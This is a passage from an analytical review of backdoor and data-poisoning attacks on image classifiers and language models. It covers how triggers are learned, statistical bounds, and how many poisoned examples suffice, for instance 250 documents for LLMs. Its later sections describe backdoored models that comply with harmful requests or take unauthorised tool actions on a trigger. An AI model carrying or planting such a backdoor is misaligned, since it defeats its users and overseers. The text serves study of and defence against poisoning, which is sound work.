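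The 2020 version of the benchmark, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues), also reports uncertainty for attacks that succeeded or failed in every trial. With a larger patch, the clean-label backdoor succeeded in all 100 trials, which the paper reports as 100 ± 5%. Whenever there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, the paper uses the largest possible standard error. This rule is crude, since it gives a range that extends to an impossible 105%, but it avoids reporting an error of zero. Two backdoor attacks that failed in all 25 trials on a harder image set are similarly reported as 0 ± 10%.

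Uncertainty from the training run is usually much larger than uncertainty from the test images, because researchers can test thousands of images but rarely train more than a few models. An attack that works in five out of five runs could still fail in as many as 45% of all runs, since five successes in a row would then happen about 5% of the time. Tajalli and colleagues trained one clean-label attack, Grond, 15 times, and it succeeded on at least 80% of inputs in every run. By the same reasoning, up to 18% of runs could still fall below 80%. These limits are pessimistic for an attack like BadNets, which has worked in many separate studies, but a few runs may be the only evidence for a new attack.

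A trigger's high success rate in one model is good evidence of how it will perform in that model, provided that later inputs resemble the test inputs. A trigger that works on 99.8% of 9,000 test images fails on 18, and it will normally fail on the same 18 if someone repeats the test, so the rate is not each image's chance of success. A digital image that someone has already tried on the model in use will almost certainly produce the same result again. Only a mathematical proof could give certainty about future training runs or untested inputs, which include every new photograph of a road sign with a trigger sticker.

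## Why a classifier learns the trigger

A classifier learns a trigger because the trigger helps it predict the labels in the training data, which lowers the training loss. It learns the shape of a stop sign for the same reason.

### How poisoned examples change the weights

The steps are easiest to follow in a simplified classifier with only two labels. Suppose it gives an image of a stop sign the score

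s = −5 + w·z

The −5 stands for everything in the image that points to the correct label. The number z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight the classifier gives to the trigger. The probability of the target label is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score, so the classifier predicts the target label when s is positive. The loss on a poisoned example is the negative logarithm of that probability.

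| Trigger weight w | Probability of the target label | Loss on the poisoned example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 5.01 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

At first w is near zero and the loss on the poisoned examples is high, because their assigned label contradicts the rest of the image. Each training step then raises w in proportion to the total of 1 − p over the poisoned examples, where p is the probability the classifier gives the target label. Clean examples don't change w, because w has no effect on an image without the trigger, so w grows until the classifier fits the poisoned examples. By then 1 − p is close to zero and w nearly stops growing.

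The classifier could also fit the poisoned examples by weakening its response to the ordinary features of stop signs, but that would raise the loss on the many clean stop signs. It could memorise the details of each poisoned image, but those differ from image to image, while the trigger is the same in all of them. The poisoned examples' changes to the trigger weight therefore add up, while most of their other changes cancel out or are counteracted by the clean data.

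The same arithmetic suggests why a learned trigger can fail. If the rest of another image contributes −12 instead of −5, a trigger weight of 10 gives a score of −2 and a 12% probability of the target label. Real networks don't simply add up evidence, but *One Pixel is All I Need* described failures of this kind.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, measured how a network's response to a trigger grows with the number of poisoned examples. They put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them the target label. Then they trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data, so that the number of poisoned examples varied by chance. Models trained on more poisoned examples favoured the target label more strongly on images with the square, but their output on clean images did not change.

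They call the rate of this increase the strength of a feature:

strength(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains k such examples. The strength varies. In a setting with 5% of the data poisoned, it was practically zero because even half of the data contained enough poisoned examples to teach the trigger fully. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on only 30% of the data rather than half, additional poisoned examples had a clear effect again. The simplified classifier behaves the same way because 1 − p shrinks as the fit improves.

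### Filters and neurons that respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues looked inside their backdoored networks for the parts that detect the trigger. The early layers contain filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the image to find a particular pattern. In the digit networks, some first-layer filters appeared to detect only the trigger, both when it was a single pixel and when it was a small pattern.

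They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks. They suggest that because the stickers appear at many sizes and angles, the network may build its detector over several layers, as it does for other complex shapes. However, the last layer of filters contained three groups of neurons (units that each compute one value) that were active when the sticker was present and inactive otherwise. The sticker did not affect the other neurons in that layer.

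This comparison used averages over many images, so it cannot rule out exceptions on individual ones. It also shows only that the neurons respond to the trigger, not that they cause the wrong label. A later experiment gives some evidence that they do. The same neurons still respond to the sticker after someone retrains the network's final layers on Swedish signs. Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by 20. Accuracy fell from 61.6% to 45.1% on stickered signs and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean signs. The larger drop on stickered signs suggests that these neurons cause much of the backdoor's effect, though the drop on clean signs suggests that they do more than detect the trigger.

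*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) applies a more selective version of this test to language models. It splits a model's internal activity into many features, finds those that differ most between clean and suspicious inputs, and resets them to the values they have in an unpoisoned model. If those features carry the backdoor, resetting them should weaken it. The paper concludes that backdoors do work through identifiable features, but that the features vary with the kind of attack. Single trigger detectors like those in the digit networks are therefore probably not typical.

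*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) measured how much information networks' internal values carried during training under six attacks. At certain phases, the poisoned examples developed differently from the clean classes, and the pattern was not the same for every attack.

### Backdoors as spurious correlations

Classifiers also learn misleading patterns that nobody planted. In some datasets used to train language models to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "nobody" and "never" occur mostly in pairs labelled as contradictions. Models trained on these datasets tend to answer "contradiction" when a pair contains such a word, without comparing the sentences. A link like this between a simple feature and a label, which holds in the training data but not in general, is called a spurious correlation.

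He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, argue that a backdoor is a deliberate case of the same thing. If an attacker inserts the meaningless word "mb" into film reviews and labels them negative, then nearly every training review with "mb" is negative. They measure how unusual such a link is with a z-score:

z = (p̂ − p) / √( p(1 − p) / n )

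Here n is the number of training texts that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those texts with a given label, and p is the share of all training texts with that label. If there are two equally common labels, a word that appears only in texts with one label gets a z-score of √n, which is 10 for a word in 100 texts and 100 for a word in 10,000.

In one experiment, researchers poisoned 20% of several text collections, so the trigger words stood out as extreme outliers. They then deleted the training texts with the most extreme features, including unusual words and sentence structures, and trained BERT classifiers on the rest. The table compares the results with the baseline rate.

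| Texts | Trigger | Success without filtering | Success after filtering | Baseline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Inserted words | 100.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Film reviews | Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Film reviews | Sentence structure | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| Offensive posts | Inserted words | 99.9% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| News | Inserted words | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
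| News | Sentence structure | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |

When the trigger was an inserted word or sentence, breaking the correlation lowered the success rate almost exactly to the baseline. This is good evidence that the classifier had learned the correlation. The failure on news is consistent with this. The filter caught about 93% of the poisoned articles there, but the ones it missed, about 1.4% of the original training set, were enough for the classifier to learn the trigger.

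The filter also deleted between 3.5% and 37.6% of the clean texts, depending on the collection and the attack. In ordinary language, "terrible" is naturally more common in negative reviews, which contradicts the assumption by He et al. that a legitimate simple feature should be spread evenly over the labels. A high z-score therefore shows that a feature is strongly linked to a label, but not that anyone planted it. The method works when a trigger is linked to a label far more strongly than ordinary words are, which is easier to achieve at a poisoning rate of 20% than at 1%. On film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger, a version of the filter that looked only at words missed about 1% of the poisoned texts at the 20% rate and 17% at the 1% rate.

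### Whether a trigger differs from a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues go further and argue that, without additional assumptions, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature of the data. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, so containing a trigger, such as a red square, is a feature just as having cat ears is.

They support the claim with examples in which planted and natural features look alike. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto images of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these images were then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Cats in hats are rare but plausible, so similar images could have been in the dataset anyway. In another example, adding a tennis ball to an image could make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball",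 even though they hadn't altered its training data. They also cite earlier work in which antlers made a model more likely to classify other animals as deer.

Their last premise is that nobody has a precise mathematical description of natural images, which a detector could use to flag images too improbable to be genuine. They conclude that without this description, a detector has no basis for treating the hat as an attack and the tennis ball as an ordinary feature.

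Other studies suggest that natural triggers are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted trigger, including some in text models. In one example, the natural patch covered about a fifth as many pixels as the planted one. *EX-RAY* (2021) examined a round of TrojAI, a US competition to detect backdoored models. Up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones, causing many false alarms. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still treats such false alarms as a primary concern.

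People can often tell the difference by using outside knowledge. Anyone who sees a stop sign with a yellow sticker labelled as a speed-limit sign will notice that something is wrong, because they know what stop signs look like. Khaddaj and colleagues count that kind of knowledge as an assumption, so their claim still holds, though it is narrower than it first sounds. It applies most directly to clean-label attacks like the hats, where checking the labels doesn't help.

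According to *EX-RAY*, natural triggers are also usually strong features of the target class, as antlers are of deer, whereas a planted yellow sticker has nothing to do with speed limits. This difference is a useful clue but not a reliable test, because an attacker can plant a trigger that is related to the target class.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no method can detect every backdoor without knowing anything about the attack, unless the data can take only very few values. They add that detectors can still work in specific situations.

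To make detection possible, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They reason that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger. In eight settings on CIFAR-10, they deleted the 10% or 20% of examples that their method ranked most suspicious and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images rose from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, within one point of the accuracy on clean images. The assumption suits these attacks, but a trigger that works on only a few inputs may not be the strongest feature, so the method could miss it.

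### Limits on the error for triggered inputs

A trigger's status as a feature doesn't determine how often it will work. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derive mathematical limits on this. They consider two labels, 1 and 0, with 0 as the target. Each training example has a probability ρ of being poisoned. The attacker adds the same shift η to every poisoned input and sets its label to 0, whatever its true class. For an image, η is a list of amounts to add to the pixel values. The training data then come from a mixture of two distributions:

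μ(mix) = (1 − ρ) · μ(clean) + ρ · μ(triggered)

The limits concern the risk R, which is the average loss between the probability that the classifier gives to label 1 and the correct probability. For a triggered input the correct probability is 0, because the attacker wants label 0. For a clean input it is the true probability of label 1. R(mix) is the risk on new data from the poisoned mixture, compared with the best possible predictions for that mixture. The upper bounds are

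R(clean) ≤ R(mix)/(1 − ρ) + C · (h/(1 − ρ))ᵃ

R(triggered) ≤ R(mix)/ρ + C · (h/ρ)ᵃ

The constants C and a depend on the loss function, and h measures how far the clean data spread in the direction of the trigger.

The terms with R(mix) arise because R(mix) is a weighted average of the risk on clean inputs, with weight 1 − ρ, and the risk on triggered inputs, with weight ρ. Neither risk can be negative, so the risk on clean inputs is at most R(mix)/(1 − ρ) and the risk on triggered inputs is at most R(mix)/ρ. With ρ = 0.01 and R(mix) = 0.001, these limits are about 0.001 and 0.1. A model that fits its data well overall may therefore be unreliable when the trigger appears.

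Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between the two probabilities and h is negligible. Every triggered input that misses the target label then has a loss of at least 0.5, so a risk of 0.1 allows up to 20% of triggered inputs to miss it. Wang and colleagues also count triggered inputs that already belong to the target class, so the misses could all come from the other class, label 1. If the two classes are equally common, up to 40% of triggered inputs from label 1 could miss the target, and the attack success rate could be as low as 60%.

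That is a worst case, in which all of the model's errors fall on triggered inputs. The upper bound shows only that a good fit to the data as a whole doesn't guarantee good results on triggered inputs when ρ is small. It doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' claim that a small ρ will lead to poor results on them.

The terms with h reflect overlap between triggered and clean inputs. Here h is the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average along the trigger's direction, for whichever class makes this probability larger. If h is large, many triggered inputs may land among clean ones. Suppose a region contains both triggered inputs and clean inputs with label 1. With ρ = 0.01, poisoned examples outnumber those clean ones only if triggered inputs are more than 99 times as dense there. Otherwise label 1 is the better prediction for the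 training data, and a classifier that learns the data perfectly will predict label 1 there even when the trigger is present.

A lower bound shows that more data cannot remove this problem:

R(triggered) ≥ C₁ · ((1 − ρ)g)ᵇ − C₂ · R(mix)^(a/b)

Here g is the lowest density of clean label-1 inputs in a small region about one trigger's length from their average, and C₁, C₂ and b are constants. As the training set grows, R(mix) usually shrinks towards zero, but the part containing g remains. The bound for clean inputs has ρ in place of 1 − ρ, so overlap can also harm clean predictions, but less when few examples are poisoned.

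### The size and direction of the trigger

Both kinds of bound fall when the trigger is larger and when it points in a direction where the clean data vary little. In such a direction, a shift of a given size moves inputs further from the clean data. Wang and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian clean data, the best direction is the one with the smallest variance. For the attack to keep up with a clean classifier that improves with more data, the trigger's length must grow roughly with √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million increases this length by a factor of only about 1.4.

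If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction succeeds in theory. The bottom right corner of MNIST images comes close to this, since it is dark in every unaltered image. However, in this theory an attack counts as successful if its risk shrinks as fast as a clean classifier's, ignoring constant factors. With ρ = 0.01, the risk on triggered inputs could remain a hundred times as high and the attack would still count. In the same paper's tests on MNIST, very faint patches worked less often than brighter ones.

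Wang and colleagues illustrated the theory with simulated points on a plane. Each class had a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, centred at (−3, 0) for label 1 and (3, 0) for the target label. They used 100 training points and ρ = 0.2, so about 20 were poisoned. The triggers had lengths of 1, 3 and 5 and pointed in five directions. The classifier predicted each label from a weighted average of the labels of nearby training points. They tested it on 1,000 inputs and repeated the whole experiment 20 times.

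Longer triggers led to fewer errors on both clean and triggered inputs. Errors on triggered inputs depended strongly on the trigger's direction and were lowest when it pointed vertically. A vertical shift of 3 is about 4.2 standard deviations, which moves a point far outside the clean data, while a horizontal shift of 3 is only 1.7. Errors on clean inputs varied less with direction, though they were higher when the trigger pointed away from the target class.

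This agrees with the theory, but the vertical direction had the smallest variance and was also at right angles to the line between the classes, and the simulation can't show which mattered more. A horizontal trigger moves points either away from the target class or towards it. If it moves them towards it, even a perfect classifier with no backdoor would give the target label to about 88% of label-1 points shifted by 5. The upper bounds also don't cover every direction in the simulation, because they require triggers pointing straight away from the target class to have a length of at least 24.

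In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) prove that, for linear classifiers with a squared loss, a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes has the most influence when it lies in the direction where the clean data vary least. Tests with ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes showed the same tendency. Because clean inputs vary so little in that direction, the classifier can respond to the trigger without misclassifying many of them.

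They also qualify the rule that larger triggers work better. Wang and colleagues assume the same trigger in training and in use. If the trigger in use has a fixed size and only the one in the training data grows, the classifier's weight on the trigger direction is approximately proportional to

q / (B + Dq²)

where q is the size of the training trigger and B and D are positive constants. This rises at first and then falls. The simplified classifier helps to explain why. A very large trigger needs only a small weight to bring the loss close to zero, and that small weight is then too weak for the smaller trigger in use. Flynn and colleagues found the same peak and decline in attack success with ResNet-18, averaged over 25 training runs.

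Evidence from more realistic attacks is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that WaNet and two others changed low-variance parts of the data more than BadNets did. They take this to confirm that those attacks are more effective. But in the repeated runs by Tajalli and colleagues, WaNet was much less consistent than BadNets. Changing low-variance parts of the data evidently doesn't guarantee that every training run will learn the trigger.

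### What the statistical account leaves out

The bounds can't explain that variation between runs because they average over training sets. They also assume that the classifier learns the poisoned mixture about as well as it would learn clean data, which may not hold in a bad run. Because their constants are unknown in practice, the bounds don't give a success rate for a particular network.

The theory covers only triggers that add the same shift to every input. This excludes rewritten texts and stickers that replace part of a photograph, since a sticker changes the pixels by different amounts in different images. The theory also assumes that the poisoned examples come from every class and all get the target label, which excludes clean-label attacks.

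Wang and colleagues also leave open what happens when ρ approaches zero. They hold ρ fixed in their results for large training sets, so the number of poisoned examples grows with the data. They conjecture that whether an attack succeeds as ρ approaches zero depends on the clean data and the learning algorithm. For example, an attack on a classifier that takes a vote among the k nearest training examples needs enough of those k to be poisoned.

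Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, address low poisoning rates with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It is a single neuron with the output

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The classifier assigns the target label when its output is negative. The squared term is large for inputs far out in the direction u, which here is the direction of the trigger, adjusted for the spread of the data. When the training data are clean, the best value of the term's coefficient β is exactly zero. Poisoned examples make β negative, which turns the term into a trigger detector that gives inputs far out in that direction the target label.

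The detector matters most when poisoned examples are rare. Let π be the poisoned share of the non-target class and A the size of the trigger relative to the spread of the data. In a linear model, the trigger's effect on the output at first grows in proportion to πA². Adding the detector's squared term makes it grow in proportion to πA⁴. If π falls by a factor of 100, the linear model needs a trigger ten times as large for the same success rate, while the model with the detector needs one about 3.2 times as large. The effect on clean accuracy is much smaller, since it depends on π².

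Success still has a ceiling below 100%. As π approaches zero, the highest possible success rate is

Φ( (1 + d²)/d )

where Φ gives the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below the value in brackets, and d is the distance of each class average from the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. With d = 1.5, a clean classifier is right 93.3% of the time and the ceiling is 98.5%. It is never lower than 97.7%, the value for d = 1. However large the trigger, random variation leaves a few inputs with so much evidence for their true class that the trigger does not outweigh it.

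These formulas are idealised because Seddik and Seddik fix u at its most favourable direction instead of letting training find it. When they trained it, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. Their main comparison with image data used artificial points drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to the images, so it didn't test whether real images follow the formulas. They also compared neural networks that could adapt their internal features during training with networks that couldn't, and those that could adapt needed a smaller trigger at every poisoning rate.

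## How much poisoned data is needed

Researchers measure the amount of poisoned data in two ways. The poison count k is the number of poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate ρ is their share of all N training examples:

ρ = k / N

An attacker who slips examples into someone else's data usually controls only the number of poisoned examples, not their percentage, because the other person decides how much data to collect. Fifty poisoned images make up 10% of a training set of 500 images but 0.01% of one with 500,000. Even so, the percentage is the standard measure of how much data an attacker can poison, according to Schwarzschild and colleagues. To see how many images one source might supply, they searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The most common source for each class provided between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results.

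Poisoning rates from different papers are not always comparable. Truong and colleagues replace images of the target class with poisoned ones and give the rate as a share of that class. A 10% rate defined this way is between 1.7% and 2.5% of the training set for their flower photographs. It is 1% for CIFAR-10, which has ten equally large classes, and would be 0.01% for a dataset with a thousand equal classes.

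The poisoning rate ρ is the number of poisoned examples k divided by the dataset size N, so no experiment can change only one of the three. If N is fixed, poisoning more examples raises both k and ρ. Finding out which of the two matters therefore requires training sets of different sizes.

### Early evidence from images

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed early on, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, that a small number of poisoned images can be enough. They attacked a face-recognition network that distinguished 1,283 people, with a dataset of about 600,000 images. The attacker knew neither the network nor its training images. The trigger was a picture of glasses pasted onto the face. With 57 poisoned images, about 0.01% of the dataset, the attack success rate was around 90%. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for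 a network trained without poisoned images. A prediction counted only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, a stricter test than usual.

How well a given number of poisoned images worked depended on the trigger. When the glasses were faint in the poisoned images and solid in the test images, 57 poisoned images gave more than 90% success with purple sunglasses but only 7.25% with large black-framed glasses. Chen and colleagues also blended a random pattern over whole images. The table shows the success rates when the pattern was equally faint in the poisoned and test images.

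| Opacity of the pattern | 115 poisoned images | 230 | 577 | 1,154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4% | 8.7% | 28.0% | 44.9% |
| 20% | 53.7% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 93.2% |

Ten times as many poisoned images raised the fainter pattern's success rate from 3% to 45%, still less than the stronger pattern achieved with 115 images.

Comparing 57 images with 600,000 also makes the poisoning look more diluted than it was. Some people had far more photographs than others, so Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per person in each pass through the training data. If the draws were random and the target person had an average number of photographs, about 470, the 57 poisoned images would have made up roughly a tenth of the training images drawn under that person's name. Adding photographs of other people would not have changed that proportion.

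Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the percentage of poisoned data is enough to describe an attack. They kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the number of CIFAR-10 images in the training set. The table shows most of their results for two backdoor attacks.

| Poisoned images | Training images | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 6% | 26% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10% | 50% |
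| 100 | 10,000 | 4% | 55% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 4% | 56% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 30% | 59% |
| 400 | 40,000 | 68% | 62% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 92% | 53% |

The standard errors are between 4 and 7 percentage points. At the same poisoning rate, the clean-label attack succeeded between 4% and 92% of the time, so a matching poisoning rate is not enough to make two attacks comparable if they were tested on datasets of different sizes.

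The training set grew along with the number of poisoned images, so the experiment does not show that this number determines whether the attack succeeds. The clean-label attack used networks trained from scratch, which learn little from a few hundred images. Even with 2,500 images, such networks classified only 60% to 69% of clean test images correctly. The hidden-trigger attack retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on CIFAR-10, and its success hardly changed between 100 and 500 poisoned images.

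Other results in the same paper show that the count and rate of poisoned images together are not enough to predict whether an attack will succeed. With 500 poisoned images out of 50,000, the clean-label attack succeeded 92% of the time in the original setting but only 1% of the time in a standardised benchmark, which allowed only smaller changes to the poisoned images and used more common training methods. In a benchmark with 2,500 training images, raising the count from 50 to 250 didn't reliably improve the success rate of either the clean-label or the hidden-trigger attack. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded in 7%, 2% and 10% of trials with 50, 100 and 250 poisoned images, respectively.

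### The case for counting examples

In the simplified classifier from the previous section, only poisoned examples change the trigger weight, so what matters is how often training presents one:

presentations = passes × k = T × ρ

where T is the total number of examples that training presents, counting repeats. Twenty poisoned examples and ten passes give 200 presentations, whether the training set has 10,000 examples or 100,000. If training instead stops after 100,000 presentations in total, the network sees poisoned examples 200 times with the smaller set but only 20 times with the larger one. Whether clean data dilute the poison therefore depends partly on whether training gets longer as the dataset grows.

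The largest experiment on this question used generative language models, which produce text instead of choosing a label. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, as is usual, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team used three random seeds for each setting.

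The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents. The larger models in this comparison were trained on more text, but Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount and got similar results.

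Souly and colleagues reported these results as changes in perplexity, a score that is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is, rather than as attack success rates. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50, and with 250 poisoned documents the increase was over 200. Because this is an average, the trigger could still have failed on some prompts.

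The paper does report success rates for existing models trained further on smaller datasets. In one experiment, the trigger was meant to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. Choosing between refusing and complying is somewhat like choosing between two labels, so this is the closest the paper comes to classification. However, nearly all the added examples were harmless requests, and the number of harmful requests with a refusal always matched the number of poisoned examples. The experiment shows that adding unrelated clean data barely weakens the attack, but it doesn't test what happens when clean examples of the same kind of request far outnumber the poisoned ones.

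A second experiment made GPT-3.5-turbo answer English questions in German when the trigger was present. Success passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

success rate = (2/N)^(0.9^k)

The exponent 0.9^k shrinks quickly as k grows, so N has little effect. By the formula, reaching 80% takes about 32 poisoned examples when N is 1,000 and about 37 when N is 100,000. Both figures are lower than those found in the experiments, probably because the printed constants are rounded. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the weak effect of N is more reliable than the exact numbers.

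None of these experiments trained a classifier. Because a classifier also learns a trigger from repeated examples, they make it plausible that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set for classifiers too, but they don't establish it. The image results from Schwarzschild and colleagues can't settle this, because in the setting where the attack worked, the researchers never held the number of poisoned examples fixed while enlarging the training set.

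### How success rises with the count

Lelle's text classifier shows how abruptly a backdoor can appear. In a series with one training run per count, the success rate was at most 1.7% with 10 or fewer poisoned examples, no higher than with none, but it rose to 25% with 15, 53% with 20 and 100% with 25. Averaged over three runs, it was 31% with 15 poisoned examples, 46% with 18, 73% with 20 and 94% with 24. Lelle added the poisoned examples to the same 546 clean ones each time, so their number and their share of the training data rose together, and it is unclear from these results which mattered.

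Based on the simplified classifier, the trigger's success rate should rise steeply as poisoned data is added. While the trigger weight is small, the trigger changes the label of almost no inputs. Once the weight is large enough to change the label of a typical input, a little more poisoned data changes many labels. The last few inputs, which have unusually strong evidence for their true label, may take much more.

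In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a threshold at much higher counts. They trained a language model that acts through software tools, with a backdoor meant to make it add an unauthorised action when the trigger was present. Across 161 training runs, they used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. That never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when almost half of the data was poisoned, and it became common from about 1,000.

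Near the threshold amount of poisoned data, the backdoor's success depended on the random seed. Four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses differed by less than 0.007, so you could not tell from the loss which runs had learned the backdoor.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, and that adding clean data offers no protection. Their runs support the first conclusion well, since grouping them by share showed no steady trend. The second conclusion is too broad for their evidence, because they increased the clean data only fourfold.

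The thresholds in these language-model studies are about 15 to 25 examples, 100 to 250 documents and 750 to 1,000 examples. There are several likely reasons for the differences:

- **The task.** Lelle's model only had to change a one-word answer. The model in *SilentCall* had to carry out the requested action and add another.
- **The trigger.** Lelle used a phrase that is rare in ordinary prompts. Pallakonda and colleagues used an ordinary detail that appears in every conversation in some form, so the model had to learn which value of it mattered.
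- **The training.** In the German-language experiment, raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.
- **The definition of success.** Pallakonda and colleagues required 90%, so they would not have counted Lelle's average of 73% with 20 examples as an installed backdoor.

The studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters. Lelle's threshold also changed with model size and trigger phrase. With five poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 58% of the time on a larger model from the same family and never on the original. With 25, changing the trigger phrase lowered the average success rate from 100% to 79%. A threshold found on one model is therefore not a safe limit for another.

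Even the choice of a cut-off is open to dispute. *RPP* (2026), which presents a method for detecting poisoned examples, considers defences unnecessary in practice when an attack succeeds less than 50% of the time. That threshold seems too high. A spam filter that lets through 40% of triggered messages has a serious problem, especially if the sender can try again.

An attack's success rate does not always rise steeply or reach 100% as the poisoning rate increases. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) varied the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 10%, using a writing style as the trigger. On one collection of film reviews, the success rate was close to 100% at a poisoning rate of 1% or 2%. On hate speech, it rose from zero to only about 60%, with most of the increase at poisoning rates below 5%. The paper varied the rate within each collection,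 so it does not show whether the difference comes from the number of texts or from their content.

For image classifiers too, the amount of poisoned data needed depends on the trigger. Truong and colleagues trained NasNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with "truck" as the target label. A faint wave pattern was highly effective when images carrying it replaced 2% of the truck images, which is about 60 images or 0.2% of the training set. A black square placed at random positions was only moderately successful, even at poisoning rates that they call impractically high.

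Many experiments poison too much of the training data to show how the success rate changes with the amount of poison. Khan and Abusager poisoned between 5% and 20% of their training data and measured success rates of at least 96.67% for every classifier, which left little room for more poison to raise them.

### Where the share still matters

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* that clean data can dilute a backdoor. They trained three language models to write short descriptions of code, so this is again text generation, not classification. The trigger was an added line of code, and the target was a fixed false description. In one experiment, they kept the number of poisoned examples at 20 while increasing the training set from 100,000 to 300,000 examples. They chose 20 because half of the code projects in their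 source collection contribute at least that many examples.

With a fixed line of code as the trigger, the success rate stayed above 60% for two of the models on datasets of up to 300,000 examples. The third model never learned the backdoor. When Wang and colleagues used all 454,451 examples, the rates for the first two models fell to 2% and 3%, and the highest rate for any trigger was 14.1%. They still say that 20 poisoned examples "successfully" implant a backdoor in the full dataset, which is true only in the sense that the backdoor sometimes works.

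The poisoning rate alone doesn't predict these results any better. At a rate of 0.01%, the attack failed completely with 10,000 training examples but worked with 200,000. That rate amounts to one poisoned example in the smaller dataset and 20 in the larger one. Wang and colleagues reasonably recommend reporting both the rate and the number of poisoned examples.

Success rates did not fall steadily as clean data increased. For one model, a trigger whose wording varied succeeded 10% of the time with 250,000 examples but more than half the time with 300,000. More clean data should not strengthen a backdoor, so chance in training probably explains part of the pattern. Chance could also explain part of the drop at 454,451 examples, though the fixed trigger failed at that size on both models.

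The upper bound in the previous section, with its term R(mix)/ρ, also leaves room for dilution but doesn't predict it.

Too large a share of poisoned data can also make a model respond without the trigger, because the model needs clean examples to learn when not to respond. Pallakonda and colleagues looked at the 63 runs in which the backdoor was installed. In 36 of them, at most half the examples were poisoned, and 31 of those 36 models performed the unauthorised action on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. In the other 27 runs, most of the examples were poisoned, and only 7 models stayed within that limit. The rest had learned the action but had not learned to restrict it to prompts with the trigger, which the attack success rate does not measure.

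The share of poisoned examples within the target class may matter more than their share of the whole dataset. *RPP* reports attack success above 95% at an overall poisoning rate of 0.3% when some classes were far larger than others. If the target class is small, 0.3% of all the data could be a large part of it, as 57 images were in the face-recognition experiment.

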